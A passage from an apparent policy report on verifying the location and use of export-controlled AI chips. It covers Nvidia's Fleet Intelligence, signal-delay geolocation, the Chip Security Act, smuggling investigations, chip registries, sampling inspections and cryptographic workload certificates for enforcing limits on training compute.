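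A slow answer would still make the check inconclusive, whether the cause was a poor connection or a smuggler hiding the chip's location. A chip that takes 100 milliseconds to answer could be up to 10,000 km away. The authority would need a rule for these cases, such as visiting any site whose chips repeatedly answer too slowly.

The distance limit applies to whatever device signs the answer. If somebody extracted the GPU's attestation key and installed it in a computer in Johor, that computer could answer the landmark server in time while the GPU was in China. The location check therefore assumes that GPU keys remain secret. TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel processors but not from a GPU.

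Fingerprinting the GPU could reduce this dependence on the key. Manufacturing variations make GPUs of the same model differ slightly, and a fingerprint would identify a chip by how those differences affect its behaviour. A computer with a copied key would not reproduce those effects. But if software on the operator's server took the fingerprint, the operator might be able to replay an old one, so the authority would also need a way to protect the fingerprinting process.

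### How Nvidia locates a chip

Nvidia has not published how Fleet Intelligence determines a chip's location. In December 2025, before the tool's general release, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate the location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* noted at the time that the company had not formally confirmed that the software could locate its hardware.

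Nvidia's later technical description covers the agent, the health checks and the attestation step, but not signal delay. It refers to "compute zones", which can be groups of servers the customer enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) observes that Nvidia did not explain in the announcement of 30 November how the geographical checks will work during audits.

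The difference matters because a label entered by the customer is only a declaration. A dishonest operator could enrol a server in a zone called "Johor" and then move it. The daily integrity check would still pass, because its measurements do not depend on the server's location. If Nvidia's own servers time the responses, however, the operator would also have to defeat the delay check.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by CSET researchers, compares five kinds of check: physical inspections, postal inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation can use GPS, the networks a chip connects to, or signal delay. The report assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, summarised it in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026).

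Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. If Fleet Intelligence takes location from the customer's own labels, it probably belongs with the inventory management tools, which failed. A version based on signal delay could qualify as one of the two methods that passed. Nvidia could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its method and the positions of its landmark servers.

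Feldgoise and colleagues also compared the cost-effectiveness of the two successful methods in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results, and Feldgoise acknowledges that signal delay has serious limitations.

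The landmark servers would be fairly cheap. Transformer cites an estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The chips would also need a firmware update, which might cost less than $1 million. A demonstration with Nvidia's H100s used servers that Google already rents out, so the authority might not have to build all the landmarks itself.

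Signal delay works only after the chip is installed and connected to a network. Avellar and Grunewald point out that it reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. They suggest using it as a first check and arranging a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Video is cheaper than a visit but easier to stage, and an operator could use AI to generate the footage.

### The Chip Security Act

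Nvidia's requirement is a policy that the company could change. The Chip Security Act would make location checks a legal condition of exporting advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster led a bipartisan group that introduced a matching bill in the House.

The original House text, *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification in every covered chip. In July 2025, the House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement text, gave exporters more choice. Its examples of acceptable mechanisms were:

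- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic certification by a company with headquarters in the United States that all the chips are accounted for
- signal delay measured from a trusted landmark server
- other mechanisms that the Secretary accepts

The second option could let a company comply without attestation from any chip. The draft limits it to companies that can show the Secretary that they keep continuous and secure control of the chips. That may be reasonable for a large US cloud company with its own buildings and staff abroad. But it would make the company's word the main evidence, and location verification was supposed to reduce reliance on that.

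The Act had not become law by 5 December 2026, but it was close. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included it, along with two other bills on chip exports to China, in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the three bills needed for inclusion in the final package. People familiar with the negotiations said the bills had changed very little, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

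In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the Act's tracking requirements, which they called "burdensome". Transformer reports that they wanted a full review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation. They warned that the Act could cost too much and still fail to achieve its goals.

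Part of the dispute is over whether 180 days is enough time. A major change to a chip's architecture usually takes two to three years, which makes that deadline look unrealistic, but supporters reply that the chips already have the necessary parts. James Petrie, a hardware security specialist who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that he did not think the update would take Nvidia much work. Transformer cites an estimate of six months. Nvidia has since promised location checks for neoclouds outside the US, which weakens the argument that such checks are infeasible, although it has not given a date.

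The security objection is harder to dismiss. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, compares the act with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government wanted to put in telephones in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone ever included it. The Center also argues that location methods can be brittle and that nobody has tested them at scale.

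The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* answers that the Act explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches, which would let somebody disable a chip remotely. The clause it quotes is narrower, saying only that the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This prevents the Commerce Department from using the Act to demand a kill switch, but it does not stop a manufacturer from adding one voluntarily or address the possibility of an ordinary bug in new location software. A check that reuses the chip's existing attestation function should add less risk than a new component would, and it does not need access to the customer's data.

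Nvidia has also been concerned that foreign customers may distrust a chip the US government can track, and that some might choose Chinese accelerators instead. Transformer treats this as a serious argument but gives no evidence of how many customers would switch.

Others doubt that the government could learn enough from a chip's location. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was running cloud services for a US company or belonged to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China. Feldgoise claims only that location checks can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling this would deter.

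### What an auditor learns from a clean inventory report

Suppose a neocloud in Johor has bought 10,000 Blackwell GPUs. A BIS auditor receives an inventory report that lists all 10,000, each with a passed integrity check from that morning and a location in Malaysia. The auditor obtained the results directly from Nvidia, and every identifier matches a chip that Nvidia sold to this company.

The auditor can conclude that 10,000 genuine chips with approved firmware answered that morning, provided nobody has extracted their keys. If the location came from signal delay, the auditor can also rule out countries beyond the distance limit. This is useful evidence against smuggling, because moving a GPU to another country and installing it there would normally take more than a day, so a chip on its way to China would miss at least one daily check.

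A chip might miss a check because it broke down, or because the operator put it in storage or reinstalled the server without the agent, so a missed check would not prove smuggling. The auditor would have to ask for an explanation and perhaps visit the site. Nvidia says it will continue visiting customers after delivery, which could help, but the auditor would then be relying on the company that sold the chips.

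The inventory report also leaves out any chip that never had the agent installed, and a shell company that intended to resell its chips would have little reason to enrol them. Even a complete inventory would provide little evidence of whether the chips stayed within the limit of 10^24 operations, because these 10,000 chips could reach it in 28 hours or less while passing every daily check.

The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, shows the limits of counting chips. US and Singaporean authorities have investigated it for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips to China, and it denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". An accurate count would be evidence that the chips were where they should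 be when Nvidia counted them, but it would not show who had been using them.

The owner's identity can make an export unlawful even if the chip stays in a permitted country. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia. Neither signal delay nor Nvidia's attestation token would reveal the parent company, so the auditor would need corporate records.

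### Who rents the chips

A customer in Shanghai can rent a GPU in Johor over the internet. The GPU's identifier, firmware and location stay the same, so a clean inventory report will look the same whoever the customer is. For a neocloud, which rents out chips, the customer's identity is the most important fact that Fleet Intelligence leaves unknown.

ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If that is roughly right, enforcement aimed only at smuggled chips would miss a large part of China's access to US technology, even if it found every smuggled chip.

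The Commerce Department addressed chip rental in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule works through licences and does not depend on what the chip reports. According to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026), a company may need a licence in two situations. The first is shipping chips to an overseas data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The second is when the operator of an overseas data centre starts using chips already on site to supply significant computing power to a Chinese company.

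The rule also requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that the first four were among the world's eight largest importers of AI chips relative to the size of their economies. Honest customers there now face extra checks. The sales executive whom Martin interviewed supported stronger safeguards but worried that the rule could end up "vilifying an entire region".

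To apply the rule to a neocloud, an auditor has to find out who its customers are, where their parent companies are headquartered and how much computing power each customer receives. The natural sources are contracts, payments and the neocloud's own usage records. Fleet Intelligence could provide a partial check on these. If a neocloud declared that it had rented out only 1,000 of its 10,000 GPUs but the utilisation data showed all of them running at full capacity, the auditor would have reason to ask more questions. The data would not help if the neocloud had declared the right number of chips but the wrong customer, or if the customer was an intermediary that resold the capacity to a Chinese company.

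Nvidia says it is implementing the remote access rules worldwide and supports legislation that would explicitly authorise them. The House has passed such a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to covered equipment if its use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. ChinaTalk warns that Chinese companies may move their rented computing from Johor to northern Virginia, because the November rule regulates exports and the use of chips in overseas data centres. A location check would correctly confirm that the chips in Virginia had never left the United States, even though Chinese companies were using them.

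## Smuggled and unregistered chips

Fleet Intelligence, like every form of attestation, covers only the chips that answer. To know how much computing power it can check, a licensing office needs a fraction:

coverage = chips that answer / chips that exist

The office can count the chips that respond to attestation requests, but it has to estimate how many exist from sales figures, trade records and searches. The owners it most wants to find will have tried to avoid showing up in any of these.

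### How chips drop out of sight

C4ADS, a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to map how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Universities and research institutions there bought at least 56 of the chips directly between July 2025 and January 2026, for about $1.7 million. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), US regulators struggle to spot these purchases because the chips are often a small part of a large order for many products, and the seller is often a regional reseller with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products.

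Other chips pass through a third country. C4ADS found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. A company's ownership can also obscure where its chips will end up. C4ADS gives the example of Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US authorities are investigating. Its ultimate owners may have ties to China.

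The university purchases and the 50 shipments total only about $15 million, while Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

In March 2026 prosecutors alleged a much larger flow, charging a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of US AI technology to China. One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro is not a defendant. According to the indictment, Sun helped stage "dummy" servers in December 2025 for a US Commerce Department officer who had come to inspect servers that were already in China.

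Attestation could have helped that officer, who could have had the servers switched on and sent each GPU a nonce to sign. A dummy without a genuine GPU has no key to sign with, so the test would have exposed the substitution, but it would not have shown where the real servers were.

The Megaspeed case is less clear. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. Neither department has announced charges. Megaspeed says inspections by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of violations, according to NDTV Profit's *US Commerce Probe Into Megaspeed Halted After Nvidia Intervened*.

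Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI computing power, quotes press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs and that Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one", which could be true of the GPUs it found installed, but about 50,000 would still be unexplained.

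The 50,000 missing GPUs may be in China, but the gap doesn't prove it. A letter from Senator Tom Cotton's office mentions a Malaysian data centre where US officials found export-controlled chips still in their boxes. Some of the missing GPUs could also have been waiting to be installed.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The estimate combines two methods. The first adds up alleged diversions, discounts them for doubtful cases, and scales up the result to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by each seller's likely volume. The medians were 530,000 and 700,000, which are fairly close given how uncertain the inputs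 are.

The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of diversion is detected. Epoch AI assumes between 10 and 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The diversion estimate is eight times higher at the bottom of that range than at the top.

Even a small shipment of smuggled chips can be enough to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time. At the speed used throughout this report, 300 H100s would reach the limit in about 39 days.

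### The count of chips and owners

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of these chips, or 78 per cent, to an owner, and had located the facilities that house 15 per cent of the stock. The study took these figures from Epoch AI.

The unit is probably the H100-equivalent, although the study refers simply to chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies the same total of about 20 million. A registry would have to list physical chips, and this figure does not directly give their number.

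Epoch AI's *Methodology* bases its estimates of chip ownership on chipmakers' sales rather than on tracking individual chips. The researchers divided Nvidia's sales among its customers using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. They assigned Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese customers as a group. The estimates are reasonable evidence of how much computing power a large company owns, but they give an inspector no serial numbers or addresses.

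| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI names individually | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese customers as a group | 1.12 million | 6% |
| All others | 3.36 million | 17% |

The 4.5 million chips in the last two rows are not all hidden, since the "others" include well-known smaller companies such as Tesla. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that further work could trace all but roughly a million of these chips, and it uses that number as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This bound gives little reassurance if the limit is as low as 10^24 operations, because a million H100s working together would reach it in 17 minutes.

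The first row also includes some chips that are not where they should be. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that chipmakers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. Diverting a chip after that delivery would not change the estimate. The figure for Chinese customers leaves out smuggled chips, so most of these are presumably among the "others". If all 660,000 were there, they would make up about a fifth of that row.

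The 15 per cent figure is out of date. It dates from late 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 large US sites with about 2.5 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the data centre database puts coverage at 46 per cent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. In about a year, public researchers have therefore roughly tripled the share they can locate. Much of the rest may be in ordinary data centres that researchers have not examined yet, because they generally start with the largest.

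### When a registered chip does not answer

An authority can see from its list that a registered chip has stopped responding, but finding out why is harder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that AI chips have no network connection of their own. Many data centres operate behind firewalls, and some deliberately have no link to the internet. The largest cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once.

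A new chip may also have sent no attestation simply because it is not yet in use. According to Epoch AI, weeks or months can pass between the delivery of hardware and its first use in a data centre. An operator that is expanding quickly would therefore always have some registered chips that have never sent an attestation.

| Reason for silence | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| The chip is in storage | Open the box and read the chip's identity |
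| The chip is broken | Examine the chip, or the manufacturer's record of its return |
| The operator has switched it off | Have it switched on and request a report |
| The site has no outside connection | Bring a nonce to the site and take the signed report away |
| Somebody has diverted it | Ask for the chip, which the operator cannot produce |

All of these checks require a visit, or at least the return of the chip. From a distance the five cases look the same.

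A missing report is also weak evidence of diversion when diversion is rare. Suppose that on a given day 100 of 10,000 registered chips fail to report for innocent reasons and another 10 fail to report because somebody has diverted them. An office that treated all 110 as smuggled would be wrong about 100 of them.

The office could make a chip's silence more informative by requiring operators to report breakdowns, and to report storage and planned shutdowns in advance. An unexplained silence would then be unusual enough to justify a visit. A dishonest operator could still report a diverted chip as broken, so the office would need to inspect broken chips before removing them from the list.

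### Checking 60 chips out of 10,000

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip to discover that many are missing. Suppose 500 of an operator's 10,000 registered chips, or 5 per cent, are gone. The inspector picks 60 at random from the list and asks to see each one. The probability of finding at least one gap is approximately

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

or 95 per cent. If each server holds eight GPUs, the inspector has to open at most 60 of the site's 1,250 servers.

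The same sample is much less effective against a small diversion.

| Chips missing | Chance that 60 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 500 of 10,000 | 95% | About 60 |
| 100 of 10,000 | 45% | About 300 |
| 16 of 10,000 | 9% | About 1,700 |
| Any number that were never on the list | 0% | No number is enough |

MIRI's draft treaty allows at most 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, so an inspector would have to check about a sixth of the site to detect a diversion of that size.

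The calculation assumes that the operator cannot predict the sample or move chips between buildings during the visit, and that the inspector can identify each chip reliably. Printed labels are not enough to identify a chip. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* describes an alleged network that replaced the labels on H100 and H200 chips with those of a fictional brand called "Sandkyan". Relabeling a chip does not change the key fused into it, so an inspector who requested an attestation report would still get the chip's real identity.

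The last row of the table would stay at zero even if the inspector checked all 10,000 registered chips. An operator could keep 2,000 unregistered GPUs in the next room, and a sample drawn from the list would never include one. The inspector can partly solve this by also choosing servers at random from the floor and looking up their chips on the list. This could catch unregistered chips in any building the inspector entered, but not in a building the authority didn't know existed.

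### Completing the list

A registry is easiest to start at the factory because very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all of them, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the necessary lithography machines. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore considers it feasible to track every new accelerator from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored facility.

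Nvidia already certifies a unique identity for each GPU, so it could presumably supply the chip identities for such a registry. The authority would have to add each chip's owner, location, condition and last attestation response, and both buyer and seller would have to report every sale. Nvidia's own records may not identify the final users, because many of its chips are sold through server makers and distributors.

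Even accurate factory records can name the wrong customer. CSIS mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. TSMC would have known how many chips it had made, but not that Huawei was the buyer.

A registry that began with new chips would also omit the millions already in use. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, most of these would be registered through declarations when a country joins an agreement. That should work for large cloud companies, whose purchases are visible in their accounts. But a dishonest owner of 10,000 chips could declare 9,000, and those 9,000 would pass every later check.

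Authorities can test a declaration by comparing it with deliveries:

unexplained chips = delivered − installed − stored − scrapped − resold

When an owner resells a chip, it must appear as a delivery in the buyer's account, or the record of the buyer's stock will be incomplete. The main advantage of checking an owner's chips against delivery records is that the missing chips don't have to attest, but it requires records from someone other than the owner.

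Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* describes a gap between Megaspeed's declared data centre capacity and the hardware it had imported. According to the indictment in the Super Micro case, as quoted by Epoch AI, the company buying the servers could not store or use so many. An office that compared the orders with the buyer's buildings and power supply might have become suspicious early.

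A registry also has to track changes in name and ownership. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary nevertheless received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission.

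### Searching for hidden sites

If chips were never registered and can't be traced through delivery records, someone has to find the building they are in. Epoch AI searches satellite images for cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. It combines the images with building permits, air quality permits and company statements.

*How to Catch a GPU* estimates that detection of data centres becomes unreliable below about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. It bases this figure on a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5 to 3.2 megawatts).

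Large sites are easier to spot than small ones, mostly because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are rare on such a small building. Smaller sites can use the same cooling equipment as ordinary businesses.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
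|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 116 days |

A site could therefore be 100 times smaller than the smallest one that can be reliably detected and still break the limit within four months. Electricity records can also miss small sites. A data centre's demand is unusually steady day and night, but many businesses draw 0.1 megawatts, and a factory that runs around the clock could hide a much larger load.

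The 10-megawatt figure is based on a single analysis with only four small sites, and *How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, the study does not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it considers the upper end difficult to conceal.

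Some large sites are inconspicuous even when nobody tries to hide them. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI also warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts because they attract less news coverage. An analyst may be able to recognise a 10-megawatt site in a satellite image, but first has to find the right image.

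An evader could also divide the work among several small sites. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) assumes, as a precaution, that developers will be able to train large models across separate data centres with little loss of efficiency, and concludes that an agreement would have to cover small sites too. Under that assumption, ten containers with 100 H100s each would reach 10^24 operations in about 12 days, and none of them would look unusual from above.

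Employees may be a better source than satellites at this scale because they know what is in the building. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends rewards and protection for whistleblowers. But a small site needs few staff, so fewer people could report it.

### Older chips and chips made outside the regime

Factory tracking cannot help with chips that left the factory years ago. In the records that C4ADS examined, a state-owned Chinese institute had bought four A100s, which the United States has restricted since October 2022. Shanghai Maritime University was seeking two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. Fleet Intelligence does not attest GPUs this old, even if their owner enrols them.

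Older chips are slower but still useful. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s as 126 H100-equivalents, so about 51 A100s match the 16 H100s in MIRI's draft. A limit on unmonitored chips therefore has to count computing power instead of devices and include second-hand sales. *How to Catch a GPU* leaves gaming cards out of its analysis and expresses confidence in monitoring known sites, but not for older chips without built-in security. Measuring a site's power use and network traffic might cover those chips, but the paper describes this as an open question.

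Chinese accelerators raise a different problem, because their makers have no obligation to take part in a US scheme. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest supplier of AI computing power, judging by the chips' rated speeds. A Huawei chip in China is not smuggled under US export rules, so the Commerce Department has no reason to expect a report from it. But a treaty that limits training would count that chip's operations like any others. China would then have to admit inspectors to its chip factories or provide production records that other countries could check, and Huawei's chips would need an attestation system that those countries accepted.

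Satellites can find some of these chips without anyone's cooperation. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia that runs Ascend chips and has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site would have roughly 100,000, enough to perform 10^24 operations in under three hours.

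## A data centre under a limit on training compute

Suppose the authority has solved the problem of missing chips, at least at one site. The operator has declared a data centre with 10,000 accelerators, every one of them is on the register, and every one responds to attestation requests. Each chip performs 10^15 operations per second, so the whole site performs 10^19. If the operator uses a share f of that capacity for a training run it has not declared, the run reaches the limit after

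t = 10^24 / (f × 10^19) = 10^5 / f seconds

For one per cent of the capacity, f is 0.01 and t is 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Gloria Z, who gives this example, rounds the result to 100 days and calls the calculation very rough.

| Share of the site left unreported | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 28 hours |
| 10% | 12 days |
| 1% | 116 days |
| 0.3% | Just over a year |
| 0.1% | 3.2 years |

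The unreported one per cent could be 100 chips used for the hidden run all the time, or all 10,000 chips used for it for a little over 14 minutes a day. To rule out a violation over a whole year, an inspector must account for all but about 0.3 per cent of the site's computing capacity for that year. At a site with 100,000 chips, the margin shrinks to 0.03 per cent.

### A second virtual machine on the same hardware

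Attestation can succeed on all of those 116 days if the hidden run uses a second virtual machine beside the one the inspector checked. The second machine has its own memory and one or more of the server's GPUs. Any further report the inspector requests from the first machine is still correct.

The first machine cannot detect the second, because the processor isolates them from each other. Cloud customers rely on that isolation to stop other customers from reading their data, so a manufacturer could hardly remove it to help inspectors.

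Asking the GPUs for reports as well would not solve this problem. Each GPU would prove its identity and firmware, but TEE.fail showed that Nvidia's report is not tied to a virtual machine. The inspector therefore could not tell which of the two machines was using the GPU. The operator could also move a GPU to the second machine for 14 minutes after each daily check and then move it back.

Companies that use trusted execution environments to document training have the same problem. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, the technical part of a series on hardware for verifying AI rules, point out that these environments make a workload record harder to falsify but do not stop a developer from running other software outside them. The record is therefore poor evidence that the operator ran nothing else, though it is good evidence of the workloads it lists.

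### Accurate, permitted and complete declarations

Most proposals for checking a limit start with declarations. The operator records each piece of work (for instance, which server used which model on which data, and when) and replaces the confidential parts with hashes. Gloria Z divides the treaty body's task into checking that the declarations are accurate, follow the rules and are complete.

An inaccurate declaration might describe a weather simulation when the chips were training a model. It might also overstate the work. If the operator declares that a job took twice as many operations as it did, half of the declared computing time is free for something else.

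An accurate declaration can still describe a forbidden run. The operator might declare 2 × 10^24 operations without a licence and hope nobody adds up the figures. Splitting the run would make the violation harder to notice. Suppose the operator declares two runs of 6 × 10^23 operations each, with the second starting from the weights the first produced. Each run is below the limit, but together they put 1.2 × 10^24 operations into one model. The treaty body can discover this only if the declarations identify the starting weights.

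The hidden one per cent would make the claim of completeness false. Inspectors can test the accuracy of declarations by checking a random sample, but this would not reveal an undeclared run. For that, they need other evidence of what the chips were doing the rest of the time, and they would have to search for any sites they do not know about.

### Shavit's logged snapshots

Later designs build on a scheme that the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023. It has four steps.

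1. While a model trains, software on the chips regularly takes a snapshot of the weights and stores its hash in a log that the operator cannot alter.
2. The operator keeps the snapshots themselves, together with the training data and the code.
3. An inspector later reads the log and asks the operator for the snapshot that belongs to each hash.
4. On computers that both sides trust, the inspector picks two neighbouring snapshots, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the later one.

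The repeated training supports the claim of accuracy and takes far less computation than the original run. If the operator took 1,000 evenly spaced snapshots during a run of 10^24 operations, repeating the training between ten pairs of consecutive snapshots would take 10^22 operations. A trusted cluster of 100 chips could do that in 28 hours.

The log helps the inspector check that every run was declared, because a hash that matches no declared run would point to a hidden one. The inspector can then calculate the number of operations in each run from the verified code and data, and compare it with the limit.

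Researchers have run experiments on one half of the scheme, repeating parts of a training run, though Baker and colleagues describe the tests of its defences against cheating as limited. The other half, the secure log, is still only a design. One option they mention is to burn tiny fuses in the chip, which would let the software add to a count but never reduce it.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues extend the idea from snapshots of training to everything the chips do. Their design relies on secure boot to ensure that each accelerator, and each main processor that controls one, always runs the same system software. That software would produce a certificate as follows.

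1. The operator loads a job and states, in a fixed format, whether it is training or inference and where in memory the weights, training data and user data will be.
2. The system software compares the statement with the code and with the data that moves through the chips while the job runs. During training, for example, chips repeatedly combine their results in a characteristic way that involves the weights.
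3. The software checks the job against the rule, or logs enough for a later check in a protected environment.
4. The chip signs the result.

The second step is necessary because the operator could disguise the weights of a forbidden model as harmless-looking output. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, and nobody yet has a reliable method for finding weights that a job's author has tried to hide.

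For a limit of 10^24 operations, the signed record would need roughly the entries below.

| Signed entry | What the treaty body could check |
|---|---|
| Identities of all the chips that took part | The size of the cluster, and whether it included an unregistered chip |
| Hash of the code | Whether the operator later hands over the same program for recomputation |
| Hash of the starting weights | Whether the run continued an earlier one |
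| Hash of the data | Whether the recomputation uses the same data |
| Hash of the final weights | Which model came out |
| Operations, start time and end time | The total for the run |
| Serial number | Whether an earlier certificate is missing |

The list of chips matters because a cheating operator could build a mixed cluster, in which some chips run the required software and others exchange data with them without logging it. To prevent this, each chip would check that its neighbours run the software before exchanging data with them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests using encrypted connections between components to verify which chips form a cluster. The same connections could limit a cluster's size, but the cap would have to be about 31 chips to keep every cluster below 10^24 operations over a year.

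The first six entries support accuracy and permission. They do nothing for completeness if the operator can delete an inconvenient certificate, and Baker and colleagues offer four remedies:

- The chip counts its certificates in secure storage and signs the count, so a missing one leaves a gap.
- The chip keeps the certificates in memory and also records how long it has been running, so a restart that wiped them would show.
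- The certificates state how many chip-hours each job used, and the treaty body compares the sum with the total for the site.
- The chip slows down unless it regularly receives confirmation that the treaty body has its certificates.

All four work only while the required software is running. Many chips let their owner switch secure boot off, and an operator who restarted a chip with other software could train on it without producing any certificate. Baker and colleagues propose a hardware counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without the signed firmware. They also suggest requesting attestation at random times and requiring a fast answer.

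If remedies of this kind worked, the certificates would come from software running beneath both virtual machines, so they would expose the second one. The measurement of that software would have to cover everything that can change its behaviour, which WhatsApp's measurement did not.

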